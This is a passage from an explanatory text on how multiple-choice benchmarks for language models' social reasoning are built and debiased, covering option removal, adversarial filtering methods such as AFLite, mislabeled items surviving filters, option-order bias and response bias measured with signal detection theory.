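Models usually score lower when the answer options are removed. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that average accuracy on medical questions dropped from 82.3% to 50.9%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a drop from 66% to 51% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, and from 91% to 77% for the best model.

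Some of this drop has causes other than shortcuts in the options. Someone who knows 51% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would score about 63% with four options. Guessing therefore accounts for 12 of the 31 points in the medical study and for most of the average drop on GPQA-Diamond. Options also show how specific an answer should be, so without them a model can give a correct answer that doesn't match the gold label.

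This last problem is serious for social items. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their exam questions because the questions were too vague without the options or had several correct answers. "What will Alex want to do next?" has both faults. Alex might want to apologize, order a pizza or keep the dog away from the food, but a model that checks answers against the gold label, "mop up", would mark all three wrong. Free answers suit questions with one short answer that the story determines, such as where Sally will look.

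### When options hurt reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, sometimes do better on theory-of-mind tests without options. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the options from Hi-ToM, a benchmark that asks where one character thinks another thinks an object is, with up to four nested beliefs. Its questions can list up to 15 containers as options.

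| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary mode | 55.7% | 51.0% |

Gong and colleagues also read some of the models' reasoning. When given options, a model tended to jump between containers looking for reasons to pick one, whereas without options it followed the story step by step. They conclude that the options encourage reasoning models to match answers instead of working them out, while ordinary models depend on the options for help.

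The length limit could explain part of this. Gong and colleagues capped most responses at 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which is very roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. Many of these errors may therefore be responses that were cut off before reaching an answer, since checking up to 15 options takes many tokens. This explanation also fits two other results: OpenAI's o3 did worse when told to reason for longer, and Qwen3-8B did better when the researchers stopped its reasoning early and made it answer. Counting the unfinished responses with and without options would show how much of the gain comes from avoiding the length limit.

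They also tried hiding the options while the model reasoned, then showing them so it could choose the closest one. This helped on Hi-ToM but not on ToMBench or ToMATO, two benchmarks with more open-ended questions. In one ToMBench item, the question is why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang. The model decided the smile might signal agreement to go to the park, which none of the four options mentions.

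Doing better without options doesn't prove that a model is reasoning about beliefs either. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to suggest simple rules that might solve theory-of-mind benchmarks, then tested the rules on new items. One rule answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions correctly. When asked where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, it gives the place where the beans were when Nathan left the room. The rule ignores Emma and Jack and doesn't need the options.

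Four of the eight benchmarks examined had shortcuts of some kind. Questions that only require keeping track of objects and people were the most vulnerable, and questions about intentions were much less so. This is awkward for anyone who wants to replace the options with free answers, because questions about an object's location are the easiest to grade that way.

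## Adversarial filtering of items and answer options

Partial-input tests can show that a benchmark has shortcuts, but they don't remove them. Rewriting thousands of items by hand is slow and, as the MoMentS pilot showed, may not work. In adversarial filtering, a program finds the items or distractors that a model handles easily, then deletes those items or replaces those distractors. Replacing distractors keeps every item but requires a supply of spares, while deleting items requires no new text but shrinks the benchmark and can change what it tests.

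### Replacing easy distractors

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, used replacement to build a benchmark of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. In one item, a woman on a stage sits down at a piano. The correct option comes from the video's next caption, in which she nervously puts her fingers on the keys. The distractors come from a language model, and in one of them she watches dancers from the crowd. The method works like this:

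1. For each item, the language model writes 1,023 possible endings. Nine of them become the current distractors.
2. The program splits the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. On the training items, it trains a discriminator, a classifier that scores how likely an ending is to be the real one.
4. In each test item, it looks for easy distractors, which are those that score lower than the real ending. It replaces up to two of them with unused endings that score higher than the ones they replace.
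5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with a new random split until the discriminator's accuracy stops falling.

The discriminator trains on some items and classifies others, so it can succeed only by using patterns that carry over between items, such as a typical length or a frequently used word.

The discriminator for SWAG combined four simple models based on length, word choice and predictability of wording. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance during filtering. Crowd workers then ranked the real ending against five generated ones, and an item stayed only if they put the real ending in their top two. People scored 88% on the finished benchmark, and the best models of the time scored below 60%.

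BERT, a language model later used as the baseline for Social IQA, soon closed this gap, reaching 86.7%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, and 60.4% when the words within each ending were also scrambled. The filter had removed the cues that its own simple models could detect, but BERT could detect others.

They then ran the filter again with BERT-Large as the discriminator. With endings from SWAG's original language model, accuracy never dropped below about 75%, because the filter can only choose from the endings it has, and none of the spare ones were good enough to fool BERT. With endings from GPT, which generates better text, accuracy dropped below 30%.

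Better writing also made some of the generated endings realistic, so people at first scored only 60% on the items based on video captions. Over several rounds, workers flagged these endings and the researchers replaced them, which raised human accuracy to 94%. BERT-Large's accuracy on these items also rose, from 25.5% to about 52%, though part of the increase may be because the final model trained for longer.

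On HellaSwag, a majority vote of five people scored 95.6% overall, and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. In 2019 the researchers estimated that reaching the human score without better methods would take over 100,000 years of computing on one graphics card. Models approached the human score much sooner. A small classifier from Chandak and colleagues scored 87% when it saw only the answer options.

For most social benchmarks, the main obstacle to replacing distractors is the lack of spare ones. Social IQA had four wrong answers per item and used two. A language model could now write hundreds more, but a model that writes convincing wrong answers to "What will Alex want to do next?" will also write many that are right, so people would have to check whatever the filter selects.

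### Deleting easy items

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, a deletion method whose name is short for lightweight adversarial filtering. The benchmark tests whether a model can identify who or what a sentence refers to. For example, if Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, which of them had less time to get ready for school?

AFLite starts by turning each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces when it reads the item. The embeddings stay fixed, so the program only has to train linear classifiers, which add up the numbers with different weights and are very fast to train. In pseudocode:

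```
S = all items, each with its embedding and gold label
while S has more than t items:
    repeat n times:
        choose t items from S at random
        train a linear classifier on them
        predict the label of every other item in S
    for each item in S:
        score = correct held-out predictions / all held-out predictions
    R = up to k items with the highest scores, all at or above the threshold
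    delete R from S
    if R has fewer than k items: stop
return S
```

WinoGrande used t = 10,000, n = 64, k = 500 and a threshold of 0.75. The embeddings came from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which the researchers had first trained on 5,000 items that they then discarded. The filter kept 12,282 of about 47,000 items.

The score measures how predictable an item is. If every item has the same number of held-out predictions, the average score equals the classifiers' accuracy, so deleting the highest-scoring items is a quick way to lower that accuracy. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe this as an approximation. The ideal method would find the subset of items on which classifiers do worst, but there are far too many subsets to check.

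This example uses five items and invented scores, with t = 2, n = 10, k = 2 and a threshold of 0.75.

| Item | Correct held-out predictions, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remy at the hotel | 6 of 6 (1.00), deleted | |
| Alex's spill | 6 of 6 (1.00), deleted | |
| Robin's prize | 5 of 6 (0.83) | 2 of 4 (0.50) |
| Sally's marble | 3 of 6 (0.50) | 1 of 3 (0.33) |
| Ash's test | 1 of 6 (0.17) | 1 of 3 (0.33) |

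Three items reach the threshold in round 1, but the program may delete only two, so it deletes the items about Remy and Alex. In round 2 the classifiers can no longer learn from those items, and the score of Robin's item drops to 0.50. No item reaches the threshold, so the program stops. If it had deleted all three in round 1, it would have lost Robin's item, which was predictable only because of the other two. Ash's item also remains, although its gold label is arbitrary.

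Repeated filtering also catches more shortcuts than a single round. Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which Gururangan and colleagues had found telltale words. RoBERTa scored 62.6% on the AFLite-filtered version, compared with 72.1% on a version from which a single round with a single model had removed the same number of items.

### Whether the deleted items were the flawed ones

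A lower score doesn't prove that a filter has removed shortcuts, since deleting any easy items would lower it. A more direct check is to see whether a partial-input test gets harder. These are the SNLI results before and after filtering, with a control in which the researchers deleted training items at random:

| Who answered | Original | Random deletion | AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, complete item | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
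| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The second row suggests that AFLite did remove many shortcuts, though 48.5% is still well above the 33% expected by chance. The last row shows that human performance also fell by about 10 points, which shortcuts in the second sentence can't easily explain. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may also delete items that are easy for good reasons.

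AFLite uses embeddings of complete items. If a model understands a story well enough to answer correctly, its embedding may reflect that understanding, and AFLite will delete the item just as it would delete one with a giveaway. *Back to Square One* (2021), a study of WinoGrande and similar tests, adds that it is unclear how free of artifacts a dataset is after AFLite.

AFLite can also break up paired items. WinoGrande's writers produced nearly identical sentences in pairs, such as one asking who had less time and one asking who had more. As with CogToM's two questions about Xiaohong, a guesser who sees only the options can't get both right. The filter often deleted only one sentence of a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining items had lost their partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half. A social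 benchmark that relies on pairs should keep both items or delete both.

Sap and colleagues applied a light version of this method to Social IQA. They used a classifier of writing style to delete easier items from the development and test sets. They also tried filtering the training set, but it made no significant difference to performance, so they left those items in. The light filter clearly left some shortcuts in place, since BERT-large still beat chance easily when given only the answer options.

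### Filtering without the video

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid one of AFLite's problems by hiding the images or video from the filter. If a model can answer a question about a video without seeing it, the model can't be relying on an understanding of the video.

The Test-set Stress-Test divides a benchmark's questions into five parts. It trains a language model on the questions, options and answers in four parts, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been tested. Each question's bias score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option or, for numerical questions, how close the model's answer is to the correct one. Comparing the average score with the same model's score before training separates what the model could already do from what it learned from the benchmark.

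| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench asks about the layout of rooms in videos, and software generated most of its questions from templates. Qwen2-7B gained about 18 points on it after training, by learning regularities such as that over half of the counting questions have the answer "2". MMStar's builders had already removed questions that models could answer without the image. Before training, the two benchmarks look equally free of shortcuts, so an ordinary test with the video hidden would have missed the difference between them.

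On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, training didn't help. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, which suggests it relied on general knowledge.

Iterative Bias Pruning then deletes the questions with the highest bias scores in batches, recomputing the scores after each batch. To see if it worked, Brown and colleagues measured how much a model's score drops without the video. This gap should widen if the deleted questions were the ones that didn't need it. They compared each method with deleting the same number of questions at random. On VSI-Bench, where the gap was 12.4 points to begin with, a video model that had trained on 10,000 similar questions gave these results:

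| Method | Questions deleted | Gap | Gap after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, with multiple-choice and numerical questions ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Hand-written rules | 54% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The most effective method used rules written separately for each type of question, rather than automatic filtering. One rule, for example, removed objects close to the average size for their category. The researchers released the result as VSI-Bench-Debiased. The model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. However, the gap between the two scores widened by more than three points for only two of the seven models they tested, the two that had started with the highest scores without the video.

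On MMMU, pruning 100 questions moved a model's gap in the intended direction, from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Random deletion produced gaps from 4.6 to 8.8, so the pruning had no detectable effect.

### Using the method on videos of people

The same approach would suit a benchmark like MoMentS, whose questions are about characters in short films. The filter should get the question and options but not the film, sound or transcript, because the dialogue is part of what a viewer has to interpret. For a written benchmark, the builder would withhold the story.

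All questions about one film should go in the same part of the split. Otherwise, the model could train on "Why is Xiaohong's friend grateful?" and then be tested on "How does Xiaohong's friend feel?" Brown and colleagues had a similar problem with questions about the same room. When they kept those questions together, the score of one of their filters, a set of decision trees, fell from 43.0 to 38.8.

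Comparing scores before and after training would help the builder choose a repair. If a model can answer a question without the film before training, world knowledge is probably enough to answer it, and the question needs to depend more on what happens in the film. If the model can do so only after training, the writers have probably left a pattern in the options, and a new distractor may fix the problem.

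Repairing items is usually better than deleting them, because most social benchmarks are small. A 500-item benchmark that lost 54% of its items would have 230 left, and the standard error of a score near 50% would rise from 2.2 to 3.3 points.

The builder should also avoid filtering too much. Suppose a guesser always picks the most typical reaction, and the builder deletes every item it gets right. The typical reaction is now always wrong, so in a three-option benchmark, anyone who notices this can rule out one option and score 50% instead of 33%. The builder should keep enough items in which people behave as expected for the guesser to score at chance.

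### Why bad items survive

An item with a wrong gold label looks very hard to a filter, because a model that understands the story will get it "wrong". The stricter the filter, the larger the share of such items may become. If π is the share of wrong labels before filtering, c the share of those items that survive, and f the share of all items that survive, then the share of wrong labels afterwards is

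θ = πc/f

Suppose 5% of the items in a social benchmark have wrong labels, and a filter keeps 60% of those items but only 18% of the others. The filter keeps about 20% of all items, and about 15% of the kept items have wrong labels, three times the original rate.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that other researchers had relabeled by hand. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the photographs and for 61% of those that all 66 main classifiers got wrong. These figures imply that keeping only the photographs every main classifier got wrong would retain about a fifth of the wrongly labeled photographs and under 2% of the correctly labeled ones.

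There is related evidence from text, which is closer to social stories than photographs of objects are. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) ran a version of AFLite with 18 different models. On two natural language inference datasets with five human votes per item, stronger filter models left items on which people agreed less. The items removed in the first round had very high agreement. The researchers also filtered Social IQA but did not measure agreement there.

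Some of these low-agreement items may be difficult or open to interpretation, like the one about Ash, rather than mislabeled. One SNLI item that survived AFLite describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium. Its gold label is "neutral", meaning that the description leaves open whether a man is giving a speech, but many readers would say that he is.

Badly written text can also pass the filter. Workers called about 9% of SWAG's generated endings gibberish, and other researchers later found enough writing flaws in HellaSwag to publish a cleaned subset, GoldenSwag.

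Recent benchmarks have the same weakness. The builders of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, kept questions that leading models failed. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed only 668 of the questions without changes, corrected another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Models' average scores were 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark. Expert questions are prone to errors even without this filtering, so these results don't show how many of the problems came from selecting questions that models failed.

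### Scores that depend on the filter model

Filtering can also favor a worse model whose mistakes differ from the filter's. Suppose the filter model gets 80% of the items right, and the builder keeps the 20% it gets wrong. Model X gets 85% of the original items right, and every item it gets wrong is one the filter model also got wrong. It will score 25% on the filtered benchmark. Model Y gets only 75% of the original items right, but its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, so it will still score 75%, 50 points more than Model X.

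Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that adversarial filtering rewards researchers for building models that differ from the one used as the filter without being better. Phang and colleagues found some evidence of the problem. When the filter and the tested model started from the same pretrained model, the tested model nearly always fell in the rankings, usually by several places, and never rose.

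The rankings also changed depending on which model did the filtering, partly because of noise. On one inference dataset, the strongest filter pushed every model below 45%, so small differences were enough to reorder them. The effect was milder on Social IQA, where most models stayed far above chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

The model used for filtering doesn't always score lowest on the resulting benchmark. HellaSwag used BERT-Large as its filter, and BERT-Large still scored highest of the models tested on it. But it was already the strongest model in that comparison, so filtering may have narrowed its lead without eliminating it.

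*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, shows how benchmark builders can check for this bias. Its filtering used models from five families, and the researchers compared the scores of 15 models from those families with the scores of three models from other families. Without the Claude and GPT models, the remaining eight from the filtering families averaged 5.96, slightly below the other three models' 6.17. This gives no sign that the filtering helped models from the families it used, but the comparison can't separate bias from real differences in safety.

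### Skills that disappear from the test

If the filter model is good at one part of a task, filtering may remove most of the items that test that part. Bowman and Dahl argue that this makes a benchmark less valid, because a good test should cover all the skills it claims to measure. A social benchmark might lose nearly all its questions about simple emotions and keep those about nested beliefs. A later model that has trouble with simple emotions could then still get a high score.

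Filtering can remove questions unevenly. The filtering rules for VSI-Bench-Debiased removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues advise against using it as a direct replacement for the original VSI-Bench.

Different filters also remove different questions. Brown and colleagues compared what two of their filters, a language model and the set of decision trees, deleted. Of the 1,132 questions that at least one filter deleted, only 68 were deleted by both. A builder who treats either filter's deletions as the set of flawed questions will probably remove many good ones.

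Le Bras and colleagues think filtering makes a test more varied because it removes the most repetitive items. Their filtered photographs of monarch butterflies, for example, include a cocoon as well as the usual orange wings. Filtering can also make a test less varied, so a builder should compare the mix of question types before and after. Capping the number of deletions for each type prevents the worst losses.

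Another option is to rewrite items instead of selecting them. *Social-R1* (2026) introduces ToMBench-Hard, a set of 800 theory-of-mind questions with adversarial changes meant to stop models from relying on cues such as word overlap between the question and the options. Three annotators worked on the questions independently. Rewriting takes more human effort than selecting, but it lets the builders decide how many questions to write about each skill.

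### Several filters and a human check

Phang and colleagues suggest combining several filter models so that the benchmark isn't aimed at any one of them. They note that this takes more resources and doesn't solve the problem of low agreement. Depending on the filtering rule, it could make that problem worse. If an item is kept only when every model fails it, adding models makes the filter stricter, and Guo's results suggest that more of the remaining items will have wrong labels. It is safer to flag an item only when several models can solve it without the story, because an item that one model guessed by luck then stays in.

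Human review after filtering can remove many of the bad items. For ImageNet-A, another set of photographs that a classifier got wrong, people selected clear images after the filtering. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. But review has to be thorough. Review of a similar set, ImageNet-Hard, removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet 32% of the ImageNet photographs that remained had no correct label.

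For a social benchmark, the reviewers should be new people who read the complete items without seeing the gold labels. They should also answer a sample of the deleted items. If they do much worse on the surviving items than on the deleted ones, the filter has probably kept many ambiguous or mislabeled items. The builder can then repair those items before release and publish the deleted ones separately, so other researchers can check whether a model's ranking depends on the filter.

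## Option order, labels and length

If a benchmark's correct options usually come second, or are usually the longest, a model can beat chance without understanding any of the options. Models can also be biased toward a position, such as the first. Reordering the options can change the score in either case, but the benchmark's builder is responsible for fixing only the first problem. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of option order, separates the two with a simple method: it makes every option correct equally often in every position, so any remaining order effect comes from the model.

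### Checking the dataset

Language models that write multiple-choice items tend to place the correct option in some positions more often than others. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that LLaMA models favored A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favored B, and nearly all models underused D.

A model can look biased against an option position if a dataset puts the answers to one kind of question mostly there. In a sample from the exam benchmark MMLU, Hanna and Feng (2026, *A, B, C, or Stable?*) found 41 questions whose correct answer was an option like "all of the above", and 37 of them had that answer at D. GPT-4.1 mini looked weak on questions with the answer at D, even when it rated each option separately and so couldn't prefer a position. Leaving out the "all of the above" questions raised its accuracy at D from 77.4% to 82.6%.

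Three quick checks would catch most problems of this kind. Here is an invented benchmark of 400 four-option items, where an even spread would put 100 correct options in each position:

| Position | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct options | 70 | 130 | 120 | 80 |

The first check is a chi-square test of the positions:

χ² = (30² + 30² + 20² + 20²)/100 = 26

With four positions, a chi-square value above 7.8 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the correct answers are unevenly spread across positions. The second check is the accuracy of always picking one position. Always picking B scores 32.5%, compared with 25% by chance. The third is the accuracy of always picking the longest option. If the correct option is the longest in 180 of the 400 items, this rule scores 45%, which is more than nine standard errors above chance and makes length a much bigger problem than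 position in this benchmark.

Shuffling the options fixes an uneven spread of answer positions but not differences in length. Fixing those requires trimming the correct options or lengthening the distractors, then testing the rule of always picking the shortest option in case the edits went too far. All three checks are worth running within each question type, because an even spread overall can hide a type whose answers are mostly at B.

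### Asking each question in every rotation

To test whether option order affects a model's answers, an evaluator can show it each item in all its rotations. Each rotation moves the last option to the top and every other option down one place. With k options, this takes k prompts per item, and each option appears in each position once. A model that responds only to content will pick the same option each time. The flip rate is the share of items on which the tested model's choice changes.

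*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from a small model, Phi-3-mini. The question is what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered A in all four rotations of the options. In the original order A was "heat", so an ordinary test would have marked the answer correct.

Overall accuracy can completely hide a model's preference for one answer position. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of four-option items and picks A on the rest. If the correct options are evenly spread across the four positions, it scores 70%, the same as if it chose at random on the items it can't solve. But it gets 100% of the items where the answer is A and only 60% of the others.

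*MMBench* (2023), a benchmark of questions about images, introduced a stricter rule, under which an item counts as correct only if the model gets every rotation right. The model in the example would then score 60%. The rule also changes the guessing rate, from 1/k to (1/k)^k for somebody who guesses afresh each time:

| Options | Guessing, one order | Guessing, all rotations | A model that slips on 5% of answers, all rotations |
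|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 3.7% | 86% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.4% | 81% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 0.002% | 74% |

The third column doesn't apply to guessers who use a cue in the text. A guesser who always picks the longest option picks the same one in every rotation and would still score 45% on the invented benchmark. All-rotations scoring removes the advantage from luck and position habits, but it can't replace an options-only test.

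The last column shows that, if errors are independent, the rule gets harsher as options are added. *MangaUB* (2024), a comics benchmark with up to seven options, therefore also reports whether the model's most frequent answer across the rotations is correct.

Social benchmarks have mostly dealt with option order by averaging scores or taking a vote across several orders. *MotiveBench* (2025), which tests reasoning about people's motives, averages the scores from six orders that together put the correct option in every position. *ToMBench* (2024) shuffles the options five times and takes the most frequent answer, although it ran GPT-4 models only once because their answers had been consistent in a pilot. Both methods make the score fairer to the model, but neither shows how many answers changed with the order.

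Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on the purpose. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that models ranked in broadly the same order with one pass as with all-rotations scoring. But Ok and colleagues tested 41 models with publicly available weights and found that, on benchmarks with at least three options, about 15% of model pairs changed order depending on the rotation.

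### Estimating a preference for letters

According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) reported accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% across benchmarks when they reordered the options, and suspected that models were most sensitive to order when uncertain among their top two or three choices. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) identified a preference for particular option letters as a main cause of this sensitivity and proposed a correction called PriDe.

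PriDe assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to its general liking for that letter times its liking for the option beside it. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 64% when A is "mop up" and B is "taste the food", and 56% after the two options trade places. It has chosen A both times. Each option has been at A once, so the effects of content cancel when we multiply a letter's probabilities and take the square root:

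A: √(0.64 × 0.56) = 0.60  B: √(0.36 × 0.44) = 0.40

This 60–40 split is the model's prior over letters. Dividing the original probabilities by it makes "mop up" the highest-scoring answer in both orders. PriDe estimates the prior on a small share of the items, averages the estimates, and uses the average to correct the rest, which then need to be run in only one order.

An average prior can't remove every order effect, though. In the tests by Ok and colleagues, moving the correct option from a model's worst letter to its best changed accuracy by 16.7 points on average, and PriDe reduced this to 9.6. But it barely changed the flip rate. They explain this by splitting a common bias score, the standard deviation of how often a model chooses each letter, into two factors:

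overall unevenness = flip rate × unevenness among the items that flip

PriDe mainly lowers the second factor. Asking each item twice, with the option order reversed the second time, and multiplying each option's two probabilities mainly lowers the first. This removed about a third of the flips. But a model can become more consistent by settling on wrong answers. The share of items with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8.

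### How large the effects still are

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct option at each letter in turn for all of MMLU. When models answered without reasoning first, the gap between the best and worst letter was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. English results may not carry over to other languages. On a Chinese version, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even when it reasoned step by step.

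Flip rates look worse than changes in accuracy because they count every changed answer, including changes that cancel out in the accuracy. Hanna and Feng found that 20.3% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers and 22.5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's changed in at least one rotation on their MMLU sample. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 54.7%. Telling it to reason first barely changed this rate but made its accuracy much more even across positions.

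Some flips have nothing to do with order, because a model can give different answers to exactly the same question. Ok and colleagues checked this on 535 MMLU items by asking three OpenAI models the same question in the same order twice:

| Model | Answers that changed, same order | Answers that changed, different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

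The difference was larger than chance would explain only for GPT-6 Luna. Its flip rate over four rotations was 34.2%, but not all of this can be attributed to option order, because an unknown part comes from answers that change even when the order stays the same. Anyone who reports a flip rate for a model like this should also repeat one order as a control.

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tested order effects on social items by swapping two answer options in BBQ, a set of questions that tests for stereotypes about social groups. The model gpt-oss-20B changed 2.5% to 6.4% of its answers, depending on the category. A base model with nine billion parameters changed 40% to 67% when it reasoned at length before answering, but 18% to 27% when it didn't. Li and colleagues' earlier finding that models with extended reasoning were nearly immune to position bias therefore can't hold for every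 model.

Social items may also produce more flips because their options are often close. In the open models that Ok and colleagues tested, flips were concentrated on items where the two leading options had similar probabilities. A model whose answer for Ash flips between "relieved" and "proud" may have little bias toward any letter, and the item may have two good answers. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), the share of answers that changed after a shuffle also rose with the number of options, from 4.7% with two to 17.0% with 20.

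### What a fixed shuffle can't measure

The correct option is stored first in every SocialReasonBench item, so always picking the first option would score 100% if the items were shown as stored. Huang and colleagues avoided this by shuffling each item's options using a hash of its identifier, a number that looks random but is always the same for that item. Every model and person sees the same order, and the correct options are spread about evenly over the six positions, so always picking the first option scores about 17%.

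Shuffling each item's options once removes the dataset's position bias, but it doesn't show whether a model would give the same answer if the options were in a different order. Counting how often a model chooses each position can reveal a strong overall preference, but detecting a weak one takes many answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which randomized five options on every run, Claude chose A 22.1% of the time in one set of scenarios, compared with an expected 20%. With 29,580 answers, that difference is about nine standard errors. With SocialReasonBench's 532 items, a difference of two percentage points would be only slightly more than one standard error.

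Comparing accuracy by position isn't much better, because each position has a different set of about 89 items, and the standard error of a 70% score on 89 items is nearly five points.

*Senses Wide Shut* (2026), a test of models that process video and sound, solves this by adding a shuffle number to the text it hashes, which gives each item several reproducible orders. With three shuffles, accuracy on its misleading questions changed by at most two points for five of eight open models, but Qwen3-Omni's fell by 11.2 points. Huang and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3-Omni, but they used only one order, so their results can't show whether its accuracy on their test also depends on option order.

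### Models that favor one answer

Rotating the options doesn't help if a model is biased toward an answer's wording rather than its position. Many social-judgment questions have the same two answers, such as yes and no, and a model that always answers yes will do so in either order. Psychologists call a general tendency toward one answer a response bias.

Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FriendBench*, asked people and 26 models whether two people in a 20-second conversation already knew each other. Half of the 96 pairs did. One audio model, Voxtral, answered "familiar" for every pair. A Qwen audio model declined to judge some pairs and answered "strangers" for all the others. Both scored about 50%. If 80% of the pairs had been strangers, always answering "strangers" would have scored 80%.

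Per-class recall, the share of each class that a judge gets right, exposes the habit:

| Who judged | Accuracy | Familiar pairs | Strangers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, audio | 66.7% | 39.6% | 93.8% | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| Majority vote of people, audio | 63.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% | 0.68 | −0.03 |
| Best model, video with sound | 66.7% | 41.7% | 91.7% | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| Majority vote of people, video with sound | 71.9% | 70.2% | 74.5% | 1.16 | 0.06 |

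The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two classes apart from the tendency to favor one. Let H be the share of familiar pairs that a judge calls familiar, and F the share of strangers that the judge calls familiar. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the judge can't tell the classes apart. A positive c means a bias toward "strangers", and a negative one a bias toward "familiar".

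The best audio model answered "familiar" for 19 of 48 familiar pairs and 3 of 48 pairs of strangers. Girard and colleagues add a half to each count and one to each total, because a share of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite. This gives a hit rate of H = 0.398 and a false-alarm rate of F = 0.071. Their z values are −0.26 and −1.47, so d′ is 1.21 and c is 0.86.

If the bell-curve assumption holds, a judge with the same d′ and no bias would be right about 73% of the time, so the bias lowered this model's accuracy by roughly six points. In video, the best model distinguished the classes about as well as the human majority did, and its accuracy was lower almost entirely because it favored "strangers". These estimates are rough because, with 48 pairs per class, the standard error of the audio model's d′ is about 0.3.

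Girard and colleagues considered whether models favor "strangers" because strangers are more common in the world. They doubt this explanation because the size and even the direction of the bias varied so much between models.

A response bias can also make a model look better than people. Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave models and 1,907 people a set of classic theory-of-mind tests, including one on faux pas, in which somebody says something hurtful without realizing it. A model appeared to beat people on this test, but Girard and colleagues recount that the advantage came from a response bias. If the right answer to "Did the speaker know?" is no in every story, a model that always answers no gets a perfect score. Per-class recall can't reveal this bias, because there is only one class to measure. To detect it, the test also needs stories in which the speaker did know.

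## Wrong options that identify the type of error

Accuracy and per-class recall measure how often a model is wrong, but not what kind of mistake it made. The wrong option it chose may indicate that. In the story of Sally and the marble, somebody who answers "box" has probably confused what Sally knows with where the marble really is. "Box" is therefore a diagnostic option, a distractor that points to one type of error. Most social questions allow other types of error too, so builders have to decide which ones to represent, write an option for each, and check that those who choose an option made that error.

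### Error types in tests for people

Psychologists have used such options for years in the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC). Dziobek, Fleck and colleagues (2006), in *Introducing MASC*, showed adults a 15-minute film about four people at a dinner party and paused it 46 times to ask what a character was feeling, thinking or intending. In one scene, Cliff is telling Sandra about his vacation in Sweden when Michael arrives and takes over the conversation. Sandra glances at Cliff and asks Michael whether he has ever been to Sweden, to bring Cliff back in. Wrong answers included that she wanted to see which man had the better story, and that she simply preferred the earlier topic.

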